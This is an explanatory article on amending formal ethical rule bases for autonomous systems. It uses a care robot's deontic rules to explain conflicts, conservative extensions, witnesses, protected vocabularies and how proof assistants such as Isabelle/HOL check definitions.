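# Conservative extension and conflict checking when amending formal ethical rule bases

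## What can go wrong when a rule is added to a formal ethical rule base?

A formal ethical rule base is a finite set of sentences in a logical language that state duties, permissions and prohibitions, along with the facts they depend on. It lets a machine derive what it must, may or must not do in a particular case. Such rule bases are studied in machine ethics, the field concerned with how to build autonomous systems that uphold ethical, legal and social norms. Dennis and Slavkovik's 2018 survey of the field, *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, describes two designs that reason explicitly about duties. The deontic cognitive event calculus, by Bringsjord and colleagues, uses automated theorem proving to deduce what a robot ought to do. The ethical governor, designed by Arkin and colleagues for weapons and later re-implemented by researchers for healthcare, vetoes any proposed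 action that breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled.

An amendment is a set of sentences that someone adds to an existing rule base. Few rule bases go without one, and the first can come during drafting. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, summarise a method for eliciting SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules in a structured "when, then, unless" language). Philosophers, lawyers and domain experts draft a rule, check it for conflicts with the robot's capabilities, refine it and check again. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) reports an experiment in which two engineers drafted rules with six people from other professions, including a doctor, a lawyer and an ethicist. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for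 AI Agents*, trace many subtle faults in rule sets to this mixture of expertise. They also point to changes after deployment, such as when a patient's consent or an emergency protocol changes, or when the robot meets a user whose cultural preferences the designers could not have known. A care robot for use in the European Union must also comply with the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, so a change in either can call for a new rule.

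### Models, proofs and the logic of obligation

The vocabulary of a rule base is its set of non-logical symbols, such as *fall* for "the patient has fallen" and *call* for "the robot calls a nurse". The logical symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then) are the same in every rule base. A model of a rule base is an interpretation of the symbols that makes every sentence in the base true. A rule base is consistent if it has at least one model, and it entails a sentence if the sentence is true in all its models. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is a premise, is an axiom of the logic, or follows from earlier sentences by an inference rule. In classical logic and in standard deontic logic (the basic modal logic of obligation), a rule base proves exactly the sentences it entails, so a consistent base never proves a contradiction.

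Two more symbols express norms. O *p* means "it is obligatory that *p*" and P *p* means "it is permitted that *p*". In standard deontic logic P *p* is short for ¬O ¬*p*, so that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets it out, this logic adds the following to classical propositional logic:

- O(*p* → *q*) → (O *p* → O *q*)
- O *p* → ¬O ¬*p*
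- if *p* is a theorem of the logic, then so is O *p*

The last line applies only to theorems of the logic. The sentences of a rule base are premises, so one may not infer O *p* from a premise *p*.

The axiom O *p* → ¬O ¬*p* matters most for amendments because it prevents O *p* and O ¬*p* from holding together. Every world in a model has at least one acceptable world, where everything obligatory in the original world is true, and O *p* holds if *p* is true in all the acceptable worlds. If O *p* and O ¬*p* both held, *p* would have to be both true and false in an acceptable world. Anyone who writes rules in this logic therefore assumes that duties never clash, and if two rules do clash in some case, the rules are inconsistent with the facts of that case.

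### A care robot and one new rule

Take a care robot in a nursing home, with a rule base of two rules:

- *fall* → O *call*: if the patient has fallen, the robot must call a nurse.
- *refuse* → O *record*: if the patient refuses help, the robot must record the refusal.

The rules are simple but plausible. In the reference scenario of *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), a humanoid robot looks after diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre under nine rules. One of them requires it to pause an exercise session and alert a nurse. Calinescu and colleagues discuss a prototype home robot that must call emergency support when it finds someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent.

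Suppose the staff decide that the robot should respect a refusal, and add a third rule:

- *refuse* → O ¬*call*: if the patient refuses help, the robot must not call a nurse.

The enlarged base is consistent, since its rules can all be true together in three cases. If the patient has neither fallen nor refused help, the rules are all true because none of their conditions is met. If the patient has fallen and accepts help, an acceptable world in which the robot calls a nurse makes them true. If the patient refuses help without having fallen, an acceptable world in which the robot records the refusal and calls nobody makes them true. The rules cannot all be true if the patient has fallen and refuses help, as a short proof shows.

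1. Suppose *fall* ∧ *refuse*.
2. From *fall* and *fall* → O *call*, it follows that O *call*.
3. From *refuse* and *refuse* → O ¬*call*, it follows that O ¬*call*.
4. From O *call* and the axiom O *p* → ¬O ¬*p*, it follows that ¬O ¬*call*.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition is false: ¬(*fall* ∧ *refuse*).

The old base did not prove ¬(*fall* ∧ *refuse*). Both old rules are true in a case where a patient has fallen and refuses help, and the only acceptable world is one in which the robot calls a nurse and records the refusal. The formula is false in that case, so no correct proof can derive it from the old rules.

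The staff only added a duty, but the rule base now entails that a patient cannot both fall and refuse help, even though nobody has learned anything new about patients. Once the robot detects a fall, it can derive ¬*refuse*, that the patient is not refusing help, without asking. It can also derive from a refusal that the patient has not fallen.

A factual conclusion of this form is sometimes harmless. In *Consistency and completeness of regulations*, Cholvy and Roussel give rules for drivers under which a car must stop at a red light and must not stop at a green one. Together with the no-conflicts axiom, these rules imply that no light with a car in front of it is red and green at once. This is true, and Cholvy and Roussel list it among their domain constraints, the sentences they take to hold in any state of the world. But a conclusion that no patient falls and refuses help would be false,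 because such patients exist.

Cholvy and Roussel build this difference into a stricter notion of consistency, which requires a regulation to remain consistent in every state of the world that the domain constraints allow, rather than just to have some model. They prove that a regulation fails this requirement exactly when some purely factual sentence is compatible with the constraints but makes the regulation inconsistent. The care robot's three rules fail because *fall* ∧ *refuse* is such a sentence.

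### When such a patient turns up

Suppose the robot's sensors detect a patient who has fallen and is refusing help, and its software enters *fall* and *refuse* as facts. The base now proves both O ¬*call* and ¬O ¬*call*. Any sentence *q* follows from this contradiction, a principle logicians call *ex falso quodlibet*. O ¬*call* implies O ¬*call* ∨ *q*, since a disjunction needs only one true part, and ¬O ¬*call* rules out the first part, leaving *q*. *q* also follows semantically, because the base has no models and therefore none in which *q* is false. The robot can now prove that it must call, that it must not call, that it need not record the refusal, and that the patient never fell.

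A machine's behavior in this state depends on its design. A program that acts on whatever the base proves obligatory has a proof for every action. A governor of Arkin's type would veto the call because it breaches a prohibition, and veto silence because it leaves a duty unfulfilled. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a comparable deadlock. A patient's new consent profile takes effect while outdoor monitoring of vital signs is still running. The profile forbids the tracking but the monitoring goal requires it, so the controller blocks.

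The staff could soften the amendment to *refuse* → P ¬*call*, which only permits the robot not to call the nurse, but this does not help much. By the definition of P, P ¬*call* is equivalent to ¬O *call*, which contradicts O *call*, so the base again proves ¬(*fall* ∧ *refuse*).

Deleting the axiom O *p* → ¬O ¬*p* keeps the base consistent, but the rest of standard deontic logic still combines O *call* and O ¬*call* into O(*call* ∧ ¬*call*). A contradiction implies any *q*, so O *q* follows. For the patient who falls and refuses help, every act becomes obligatory, which Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call deontic explosion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logics that tolerate conflicts give up one of the steps in that argument and so lose some ordinary inferences. For example, if someone ought to visit Tom, and ought to hand him a letter if they visit, it no longer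 follows that they ought to hand over the letter.

A contradiction in a rule base may be an accident of translation. The encyclopedia reports near-universal agreement that *p* → O *q* (if *p*, then *q* is obligatory) is a poor way to express some conditional duties, especially those that arise when someone neglects another duty. Its main example is a puzzle by Roderick Chisholm from 1963. Jones ought to go to help his neighbours; it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming; if he does not go, he ought not to tell them; and he does not go. There is nothing wrong with this description, but the most direct translation into standard deontic logic yields both a duty to tell them and a duty not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* concludes from a similar set of norms that the formalisation, the logic or our intuitions must be at fault.

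The care robot's rules lead to a contradiction under any conditional that lets one infer O *call* from a fall and O ¬*call* from a refusal. These two obligations are lines 2 and 3 of the proof, and together they contradict the no-conflicts axiom. A conditional that blocks these inferences avoids the contradiction, but then detecting a fall is no longer enough to give the robot a duty to call anyone.

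### Contradictions, new conclusions and lost conclusions

An amendment can make a rule base contradictory, create new conclusions about old matters, or remove old conclusions. A check for one of these problems can easily miss another.

A contradiction leaves the base without a model. A theorem prover searches for a proof of a contradiction, while a model finder searches for a model, which would show there is none. The care robot's amendment passes as long as the base contains only rules, but fails once it also contains *fall* and *refuse* as facts. Even then, the result depends on how the author has encoded duties. Troquard and colleagues translate a rule about opening curtains into classical logic with one variable for the duty to open them and another for the duty not to, and the translated rule allows both to be true. If the care robot's rules were encoded this way, a patient who falls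 and refuses help would give rise to two duties that no robot can fulfil together, but a prover would find no contradiction.

New conclusions about old matters are harder to see, because a base can still have many models after losing one that matters. Ruling them out requires a proof that the enlarged base is a conservative extension, meaning that it proves no sentence in the old vocabulary, or in a protected part of it, that the old base did not prove. A witness that the extension is not conservative is a description in the old vocabulary that was possible before the amendment and is impossible after it. Here the witness is *fall* ∧ *refuse*. Not every new conclusion is damage. The rule *refuse* → O ¬*call* itself uses only old words, and the staff added it because the old base did not prove it. Somebody therefore has to decide which part of the vocabulary to protect. *Fall* and *refuse*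 are obvious candidates, since a rule about calling nurses should not determine what happens to patients.

Conflicts between rules are harder to find when they depend on timing. In the home robot that Calinescu and colleagues discuss, one rule requires a call for emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm, and another forbids such a call for some minutes after a fall if the user does not assent. The rules conflict only if the alarm goes off while the ban is in force. To find such a conflict, a program has to search through possible sequences of events and their timing. Model checking also examines behaviour over time, but it starts from a model of the system and not from the rules alone. As Dennis and Slavkovik describe it, the model defines all possible executions of the system, and an algorithm tests whether a given property holds in the model. For several robots and nurses working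 under a new norm, the property might be that every fallen patient who wants help eventually gets it.

In classical logic and standard deontic logic, adding sentences to a rule base never removes old conclusions. Every model of the enlarged base also makes the old sentences true, so whatever is true in all models of the old base is true in all models of the new one. The care robot still has a duty to call after a fall even when the patient refuses, and the clash arises because that duty persists. A conclusion is lost only if someone edits or deletes a rule. For example, if someone changes "open the curtains when the user asks" to "open them when the user asks, unless the user is undressed", the new rule is weaker, and a request alone no longer implies a duty to open them.

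A defeasible rule's conclusion gives way to an exception or a stronger rule. If the rule about falls is defeasible and the rule about refusals is stronger, the amendment withdraws O *call* for the patient who has fallen and refuses help, without creating a contradiction or a false claim about patients. This is probably what the staff had in mind, but an exception can apply to more cases than intended. The home robot's ban on calling applies whenever the user does not assent, and an unconscious person cannot assent. As Calinescu and colleagues point out, the rules then never let the robot summon help for someone lying unresponsive on the floor. A consistency check alone would not detect this problem. One way to catch it is to compare the base's conclusions before and after the amendment, case by case. Another, described by Calinescu and colleagues, is to list what the robot must remain able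 to do and test the rules against that list.

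## What does it mean for an amendment to leave earlier conclusions unchanged?

A rule base proves infinitely many sentences, so nobody can compare its conclusions before and after an amendment by listing them all. Logicians ask instead whether the enlarged base proves anything new in the old vocabulary. Much of the work on this question concerns ontologies, formal descriptions of a field's terms. Botoeva, Konev and colleagues (2018), in *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*, give the example of SNOMED CT, a healthcare ontology with more than 300,000 concept names. Anyone who adds 50 names will want to be sure that the meanings of unrelated names have not changed. Ontologies and ethical rule bases are both finite sets of sentences in a logic, so the same definitions work for both.

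### Conservative extensions and witnesses

Call the old rule base *B* and the amendment *A*, so that the enlarged base is *B* ∪ *A*. The enlarged base is a conservative extension of *B* if it meets this condition:

- for every sentence *s* in the vocabulary of *B*, if *B* ∪ *A* proves *s*, then *B* proves *s*.

In classical logic and standard deontic logic, adding rules never removes a theorem. If an amendment also adds no theorems in the old vocabulary, the original and enlarged bases prove exactly the same sentences in that vocabulary. The enlarged base may still prove any number of sentences containing new terms.

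*Did I Damage my Ontology?*, by Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter, also defines a version for a chosen part Γ of the old vocabulary. *B* ∪ *A* is a conservative extension of *B* over Γ when the condition holds for every sentence whose non-logical symbols all come from Γ. Here Γ is the protected vocabulary. O and P are logical symbols, so a sentence over {*fall*, *refuse*} may contain them.

A witness is a sentence over Γ that is consistent with *B* but inconsistent with *B* ∪ *A*. In a logic with negation, every new theorem has a witness. If *B* ∪ *A* proves *s* and *B* does not, then ¬*s* is consistent with *B* but not with *B* ∪ *A*, so ¬*s* is a witness. Conversely, if *w* is a witness, then ¬*w* is a new theorem. The witness is usually easier to judge than the theorem because it describes a case. For example, a nurse can say at once whether there are patients who have fallen and refuse help.

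A conservative extension of a consistent base is always consistent, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If *B* ∪ *A* were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including *fall* ∧ ¬*fall*.
2. That sentence is in the protected vocabulary, so *B* would prove it too, and *B* would be inconsistent.

(Any other symbol in Γ would work in place of *fall*.) The care robot is a counterexample to the converse. Its three rules have a model, but they prove ¬(*fall* ∧ *refuse*), which the two old rules did not. Proving that an extension is conservative therefore also settles consistency, but finding a model of the enlarged base does not settle whether the extension is conservative.

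The definition is uninformative when the old base is already inconsistent. Such a base proves every sentence, so no amendment can add a theorem and every extension counts as conservative. The algorithm of Ghilardi and colleagues returns "conservative" when the old ontology has no models. Whoever runs the test should first check that the old base has a model.

### Why a new duty about old matters fails the full test

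If an amendment contains no new symbols, the enlarged base is conservative over the whole old vocabulary only if the old base already proved the amendment. The enlarged base proves every sentence of the amendment because it contains them all, and each is in the old vocabulary, so any sentence the old base failed to prove is a new theorem. Botoeva and colleagues call this a straightforward consequence of the definitions, and Ghilardi and colleagues use it to reduce the test for such amendments to checking whether the old base proves the amendment.

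For ethics the result is awkward, because people often amend moral rules to change the duties in situations that the rules already cover. The negation of the care robot's new rule, *refuse* → O ¬*call*, is equivalent to *refuse* ∧ P *call*, meaning that the patient refuses help and the robot may call a nurse. This formula is a witness over the full vocabulary, but it also describes the freedom that the staff wanted to remove, so they learn from the test only that their rule is new.

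An amendment that introduces a new word can pass. Suppose the staff add *refuse* → O *notify*, which requires the robot to notify the family of a refusal. Any model of the old base can be extended by making *notify* true in all its worlds. This makes the new rule true without changing the truth value of any sentence in the old vocabulary, so the new base proves no sentence in that vocabulary that the old base didn't already prove. Definitions of new words pass for a similar reason. If *emergency* is a new word that means "the patient has fallen and is not refusing help", any old model can be extended by making *emergency* true in exactly the worlds where that description holds.

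But new words can also smuggle in old conclusions. Consider an amendment with two sentences:

- *refuse* → O *respect*: if the patient refuses help, the robot must respect the patient's wishes.
- O(*respect* → ¬*call*): it is obligatory that, if the robot respects the patient's wishes, it does not call a nurse.

Either sentence would pass the full test on its own. An old model satisfies the one about refusals if *respect* is made true in every world, and the one about calling if *respect* is made false in every world. But together they prove *refuse* → O ¬*call*, so the rules again imply that no patient can fall and refuse help. Two amendments that each pass against the old base therefore still need to be tested together before both are added.

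### Which words to protect

The full test rejects every new duty stated in old words, so we need to decide which part of the vocabulary an amendment should leave alone. Ghilardi and colleagues consider an ontology with a core that should not change, surrounded by parts where changes are acceptable or even intended. For the care robot, that means protecting the words about patients, *fall* and *refuse*, and leaving *call* and *record* open to change.

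In the vocabulary {*fall*, *refuse*}, the old base proves only truths of logic, so it allows all four combinations of falling and refusing. The amendment rules out one of them, *fall* ∧ *refuse*, which is the witness that the extension is not conservative.

Alonso-Jiménez, Aranda-Corral and colleagues (2018), in *A logic-algebraic tool for reasoning with Knowledge-Based Systems*, study the conservative retraction of a base, which is everything it proves in a smaller vocabulary. They work in propositional logic, but the idea also makes sense for the care robot. The retraction of its enlarged base to {*fall*, *refuse*} amounts to the single sentence ¬(*fall* ∧ *refuse*). Whenever that sentence is true, we can choose the worlds in which the robot calls and records so that all three rules hold, whatever else is true about falls and refusals. The only damage to the protected vocabulary is therefore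 that *fall* and *refuse* can no longer be true together, and the staff need not search for more.

A different choice of protected words would have hidden this problem. Suppose the staff care most about the duty to call a nurse after a fall, and therefore protect {*fall*, *call*, *record*}. The amendment now passes. Take any model of the old base and change only the truth value of *refuse* in the actual world, so that the patient is not refusing help. The rules about refusals no longer apply, the rule about falls is still true, and every sentence in the three protected words keeps its truth value. The duty to call after a fall survives, but the amended base no longer allows for a patient who falls and refuses help. The protected words can't express this loss because describing such a patient requires the word *refuse*.

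Protecting more words can only make the test stricter. If the staff protected all four words, or any set Γ containing both *refuse* and *call*, the new rule itself would count as damage. Protecting {*fall*, *refuse*} still lets real changes through. For example, if the new duty applied only to patients who refuse help without having fallen, the amendment would pass, although it would still fail if all four words were protected.

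The result also depends on which facts about the world the old base contains. Cholvy and Roussel's traffic rules, for instance, imply that no light with a car in front of it is red and green at once. If the old base already contains that fact, the test does not report the implication as new. Otherwise, the test produces a red-and-green light as a witness, and someone has to recognise that it is harmless.

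### Same theorems or same models

The definition of conservative extension given so far concerns theorems, and logicians call it the deductive notion. Schneider's *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Ontology Languages* compares it with a model-theoretic notion. The latter requires that every model of the old base can become a model of the enlarged base without changing how the protected symbols are interpreted. Rabe (2024) describes the difference as keeping the same theorems versus keeping the same semantics.

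The model-theoretic notion implies the deductive one. If the old base does not prove a sentence *s* over Γ, then *s* is false in some model of the old base. That model can be expanded to a model of the enlarged base, where *s* is still false because its symbols keep their interpretation. So the enlarged base does not prove *s* either. The arguments above about *notify* and *emergency* used this reasoning.

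The converse also holds in propositional logic, where losing a model always produces a new theorem. A propositional model is an assignment of true or false to each symbol, and a single sentence can completely describe an assignment to finitely many symbols, as *fall* ∧ *refuse* does for two. If an assignment to the protected symbols was possible before the amendment but does not extend to any model of the enlarged base, then the enlarged base proves that the sentence describing it is false, which is a new theorem. Alonso-Jiménez and colleagues prove the underlying fact as the Lifting Lemma.

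When a rule base uses the operators O (obligatory) and P (permitted), an amendment can fail the model-theoretic test even though it proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. Suppose the staff make the robot free to greet patients or not by adding P *greet* ∧ P ¬*greet*. Both permissions are true only if the robot greets the patient in one acceptable world and doesn't in another. Some models of the old base have only one acceptable world, so no interpretation of *greet* can make the amendment true in them, and it fails the test. But we can add an exact copy of the acceptable world to any such model and let the robot greet the patient in only one of the two. No sentence of standard deontic logic in the old vocabulary can distinguish one acceptable world from two identical ones, so the amendment proves nothing new in that vocabulary. The staff seem to have no reason to worry here, so the deductive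 notion, which considers only what the amendment proves, seems the better guide in this case.

### Two approvers

Lost models can matter more when a base describes relations between people. Botoeva and colleagues give an abstract example that fits a hospital well. Suppose the old base contains one sentence and the amendment another:

- Old: every procedure has an approver.
- New: every procedure has an approver who is a nurse and an approver who is not.

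The protected vocabulary is *procedure* and *approver*, and *nurse* is a new word. Does the enlarged base prove anything new about procedures and approvers?

Suppose people can state conclusions only in ALC, a basic description logic (one of a family of logics for writing ontologies). ALC has "and", "or" and "not", and it can express that a procedure has some approver of a certain kind, or that all its approvers are of that kind, but it cannot count. The amendment then yields no new conclusions in the old vocabulary. To see why, take any model of the old base and give everything in it an exact twin, so that a procedure with one approver now has two who are alike in every respect. ALC sentences in the old vocabulary keep their truth values, because telling one person from a pair of twins would require counting. Now let one twin in each pair be a nurse and the other not. The result is a model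 of the enlarged base, and every old-vocabulary ALC sentence that was false in the original model is still false in this one.

Now suppose people can also state how many approvers a procedure has. A nurse and someone who is not a nurse cannot be the same person, so the enlarged base proves that no procedure has only one approver. The old base did not prove this, and the witness is a procedure with a single approver. This matters to a hospital with one approver on duty at night, but a check confined to ALC would have passed the amendment.

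If the old base had already required at least two approvers for every procedure, the amendment would again prove nothing new, even with counting, as Botoeva and colleagues report. But it would still rule out some of the old base's models. Imagine three people and three procedures, with a different pair of people approving each procedure. However we divide the three people into nurses and others, two of them will be in the same group, and the procedure those two approve will break the new rule. First-order logic can describe this arrangement, and in first-order logic the enlarged base proves that it never occurs. The counting language cannot express that procedures share approvers in this pattern.

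Whether an amendment is a conservative extension can depend on what the logic can express. Lutz and Wolter (2007), in *Conservative Extensions in the Lightweight Description Logic EL*, start with an ontology in which every human eats something, every plant grows in some area and everything vegetarian is healthy. They add that every human eats some food, and that food which is a plant is vegetarian. This is a conservative extension in EL, a simple logic without negation, but not in ALC, where the enlarged ontology implies that every human who eats only plants eats something vegetarian. This conclusion does not contain the new word *food*, but it cannot be stated in EL because EL cannot express "only".

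Whether an amendment leaves earlier conclusions unchanged therefore depends on the language in which those conclusions are stated, and an amendment that passes the check in a weak language may fail it in a stronger one. The sensible choice is the language people will use to query the rule base. If an auditor might ask how many people approved a procedure, the language should allow counting. The model-theoretic test avoids this choice because an amendment that passes it also passes in all of these languages, but the test also rejects harmless amendments such as the permission to greet patients.

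### Should a good amendment change conclusions?

An obvious objection to using conservative extension as a test in ethics is that people amend moral rules because the old conclusions were wrong or incomplete, so favoring amendments that change nothing seems to be a mistake. If an old rule base allowed a robot to ignore refusals, the right amendment should produce new conclusions about refusals.

Ghilardi and colleagues write that non-conservative extensions are "sometimes intended and completely acceptable", and they let the developer decide after looking at a witness. In one of their examples, a developer has described a web service that takes an integer and an array as input, and then adds that it also takes a user ID, which is neither. The witness is a service of this kind whose inputs are all integers or arrays. The developer may have meant to exclude such services by making the user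 ID compulsory, or she may have forgotten that some existing services don't take one, in which case she has found a mistake.

This is a good reply if someone reads the witness and the protected vocabulary is well chosen. A check over the full vocabulary would give the staff a warning for every new duty in old words, and they would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Warnings over {*fall*, *refuse*} are rare enough to deserve attention, but they can still be false alarms. Suppose the old base also has the word *slide*, for a patient who slides out of a chair, and the staff decide that this should count as a fall. The amendment *slide* → *fall* rules out a patient who slides without falling, which is a new conclusion about patients, but one the staff intended.

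Passing the test is no evidence that an amendment is morally sound. The rule *refuse* → O *lock* requires the robot to lock the door on a patient who refuses help. It introduces one new word and passes the full test for the same reason that *notify* did. The definition covers only an amendment's effect on earlier conclusions, and a terrible duty about a new matter can leave them all unchanged.

The definition also doesn't cover amendments that replace a rule. For example, adding "unless the user is undressed" to the rule about opening curtains removes a conclusion about requests and curtains without adding a new one. Botoeva and colleagues note that comparing versions of an ontology often involves changes of this kind, where neither version contains the other. They therefore use a more general notion, inseparability, which requires the same sentences over Γ to follow from both bases. Testing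 for it involves looking for theorems that the new base has gained and then for theorems that it has lost. In the curtain example, the test finds only a lost theorem, the duty to open the curtains for a user who asks while undressed.

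## How can an amendment be shown to be a conservative extension?

A single witness shows that an amendment is not a conservative extension, so proving that it is one requires ruling out infinitely many candidate witnesses. This is easy when the amendment only defines new words, because a definition of the right form never has a witness.

### Definitions of new words

An explicit definition states exactly when a new word applies, using only old words. The care robot's definition of an emergency is an example (↔ means "if and only if"):

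- *emergency* ↔ (*fall* ∧ ¬*refuse*)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions gives two traditional conditions. A definition must be conservative, and it must make the new word eliminable, so that every sentence containing the word is provably equivalent to one without it. In classical first-order logic, any definition that meets both conditions is equivalent to an explicit definition in a standard form.

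Defining *emergency* as *fall* ∧ ¬*refuse* is a conservative extension because the word can be removed from any proof. If the enlarged base proves a sentence *s* that does not contain *emergency*, we can replace the word with *fall* ∧ ¬*refuse* in every line of the proof. The old rules do not change, because they do not contain the word. The definition becomes (*fall* ∧ ¬*refuse*) ↔ (*fall* ∧ ¬*refuse*), which is a truth of logic. Each inference is still valid and the last line is still *s*, so the old rules alone prove *s*.

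Eliminating the word is harder when it appears in a duty. Suppose the staff add O ¬*emergency* (there ought to be no emergencies). The definition is a premise about the actual world only, so the word could apply to different situations in the acceptable worlds. Then no sentence in the old words is equivalent to O ¬*emergency*. If no rule puts one O inside another, the staff can fix this by also adding O(*emergency* ↔ (*fall* ∧ ¬*refuse*)). This addition is equally harmless, because the same replacement turns it into a theorem. Alternatively, the software can treat *emergency* as an abbreviation and expand it before reasoning starts.

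A definition can look innocent and still make a claim about the world. Suppose the staff introduce a name, *the nurse in charge*:

- for every person *x*, *x* is the nurse in charge if and only if *x* is a nurse on duty.

A name stands for exactly one person. The definition implies that the nurse in charge is on duty, so at least one nurse is on duty. If two nurses were on duty, both would be the nurse in charge, so they would be the same person. The base now proves that exactly one nurse is on duty, so the robot will conclude that there is someone to call even on a night when nobody is on duty. The encyclopedia's standard form prevents this by allowing a new name only if the base already proves that exactly one thing fits the description. The staff could instead introduce a predicate, *is in charge*, which can apply to two people or to nobody.

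Circular definitions can fail the other condition. Suppose the staff write that a refusal is binding if and only if it is not overridable, and that it is overridable if and only if it is not binding. These definitions are conservative because they prove nothing new about falls, refusals or calls, but the robot cannot use them to find out which refusals are binding.

### How proof assistants check definitions

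A proof assistant is a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. Several, including HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL, use higher-order logic (HOL), in which sentences can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals. Kunčar and Popescu (2018) explain in *Safety and Conservativity of Definitions in HOL and Isabelle/HOL* that these systems strongly discourage new axioms. Users build what they need from definitions, and a small core program called the kernel checks each one.

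To define a constant, the user equates a new symbol with an expression that does not contain it. To define a type, the user selects elements of an existing type and proves that at least one such element exists. A hospital that wanted a type of nurses on duty would therefore have to prove that at least one nurse is on duty, which the bad definition above assumed without proof.

Some systems also accept a new constant that has only a stated property, as long as the user can name something with that property. The staff could introduce *limit* as the number of minutes within which the robot must call, stating only that it is between one and five. They would give three as an example to show that such a number exists. The word cannot be eliminated, but the amendment is conservative because *limit* can stand for three in any model of the old rules.

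Isabelle/HOL goes further and allows overloading, where one constant has separate definitions for different types. For example, + can have one definition for natural numbers and another for integers. Users can declare such a constant and use it in other definitions before defining it. This is convenient, but two definitions might cover the same case, as when a nurse defines *emergency* as *fall* and a lawyer defines it as ¬*refuse*. Each definition is conservative on its own, but together they imply that a patient has fallen exactly when that patient is not refusing help. Definitions can also depend on each other in a circle.

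Kunčar and Popescu (2019), in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, describe a circle that Isabelle failed to detect until its 2016 release:

1. Declare a truth value *c* without defining it.
2. Define a type whose elements are *true* and *c*.
3. Define *c* as the statement that this type does not have exactly one element.

If *c* is true, the type has only one element, so *c* is false. If *c* is false, the type has two elements, so *c* is true. Isabelle accepted all three steps, and Kunčar and Popescu used them to prove a contradiction. The type and *c* depend on each other, but Isabelle did not track dependencies through types.

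A similar problem had arisen in the 2005 version, which barely checked overloaded definitions and accepted a pair that made a statement equivalent to its own negation. The developers tightened the checks in 2007 but still overlooked types. Kunčar and Popescu's repair requires that no two definitions cover the same case and that every chain of dependencies, through constants or types, must end. They prove that any set of definitions meeting both conditions is consistent. The correction patch for *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* makes the 2014 version reject the contradictory example, and Isabelle2016 includes the fix.

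A consistent amendment can still lead to new conclusions about old matters. In their 2018 paper, Kunčar and Popescu prove that Isabelle's definitions are also conservative over initial HOL, which is the logic with only its built-in axioms. Their proof removes defined symbols much as the argument above removed *emergency*. A defined type is harder to remove, because HOL has no equations between types. The proof replaces it with the type it came from and restricts each statement to the elements the definition picked out.

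*A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) presents the first machine-checked consistency proof for HOL with overloading and corrects a few points in Kunčar and Popescu's original argument. In *Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, Gengelbach, Åman Pohjola and Weber (2021) report that an earlier conservativity proof had inherited some of the mistaken assumptions. Their machine-checked replacement shows that a model can be extended to satisfy a new definition while keeping the interpretation of every symbol that does not depend on the definition, so these symbols in effect form a protected vocabulary.

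These guarantees do not cover every rule base, because a rule such as *fall* → O *call* is added as an axiom, not as a definition. Kunčar and Popescu discuss an axiom that no type has exactly three elements. This is consistent with initial HOL, where the size of a finite type can always be a power of two, but it becomes inconsistent if a user then defines a type with three elements, which would normally be harmless. Ordinary definitions of constants are conservative over any axioms, but overloaded ones may not be, since an axiom might already mention the constant.

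### Extending every old model

Most amendments to an ethical rule base do more than define words, so they need another kind of proof. One method is to show that the amendment passes the stricter model-theoretic test, by turning any model of the old base into a model of the enlarged base without changing how the protected words are interpreted.

The narrower duty, for patients who refuse help without having fallen, passes in this way:

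- (*refuse* ∧ ¬*fall*) → O ¬*call*

The protected vocabulary is {*fall*, *refuse*}. Take any model of the two old rules and leave *fall* and *refuse* as they are in every world. The values of *call* and *record* then depend on whether the patient has fallen in the actual world:

- If the patient has fallen, make *call* and *record* true in every world. O *call* and O *record* hold, so both old rules are true. The new rule is true because its condition is not met.
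- If the patient has not fallen, make *call* false and *record* true in every world. The rule about falls is true because its condition is not met. O *record* and O ¬*call* hold, so the other two rules are true as well.

Every sentence about falls and refusals keeps its truth value, so the amendment proves nothing new about them. For the original amendment, *refuse* → O ¬*call*, this method fails only when the patient has fallen and refuses help, so a failed attempt at a proof can help its author find the witness. But some failures don't produce a witness. The method also fails for the permission to greet patients or not, even though that amendment is conservative.

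A proof of conservativity remains valid when the robot learns new facts stated in the protected vocabulary. Suppose the enlarged base and such a fact *f* together prove a conclusion *s*, also in the protected vocabulary. Then the enlarged base alone proves *f* → *s*. Because the extension is conservative, the old base proves *f* → *s* too, so the old base and *f* together prove *s*. The staff therefore do not have to repeat the check every time a sensor detects a fall.

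### Locality tests

Choosing values for the new words takes some ingenuity, but a program can try a few simple choices. Bernardo Cuenca Grau and colleagues developed such tests, called locality tests, for ontologies. One version treats every new word as applying to nothing. In propositional or deontic logic, that means replacing each new word with "false" and checking whether every sentence of the amendment becomes a truth of logic. If so, making the new words false in every world turns any model of the old base into a model of the enlarged one. Another version replaces every new word with "true".

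Suppose the staff add the rule *fire* → O *evacuate*, where both words are new. If "false" replaces *fire*, the condition is never met, so the rule is true whatever the duty is. In the rule *refuse* → O *notify*, only *notify* is new. This rule fails the test if "false" replaces *notify*, because it then imposes a duty to do the impossible whenever a patient refuses help. It passes with "true", because a duty to bring about something that is true in every world is trivial.

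A semantic locality test uses a theorem prover to check whether the resulting sentence is logically true. A syntactic test only simplifies the sentence by fixed rules, such as "false and anything is false". It is very fast, because its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the amendment, but it can miss some logical truths that a prover would detect.

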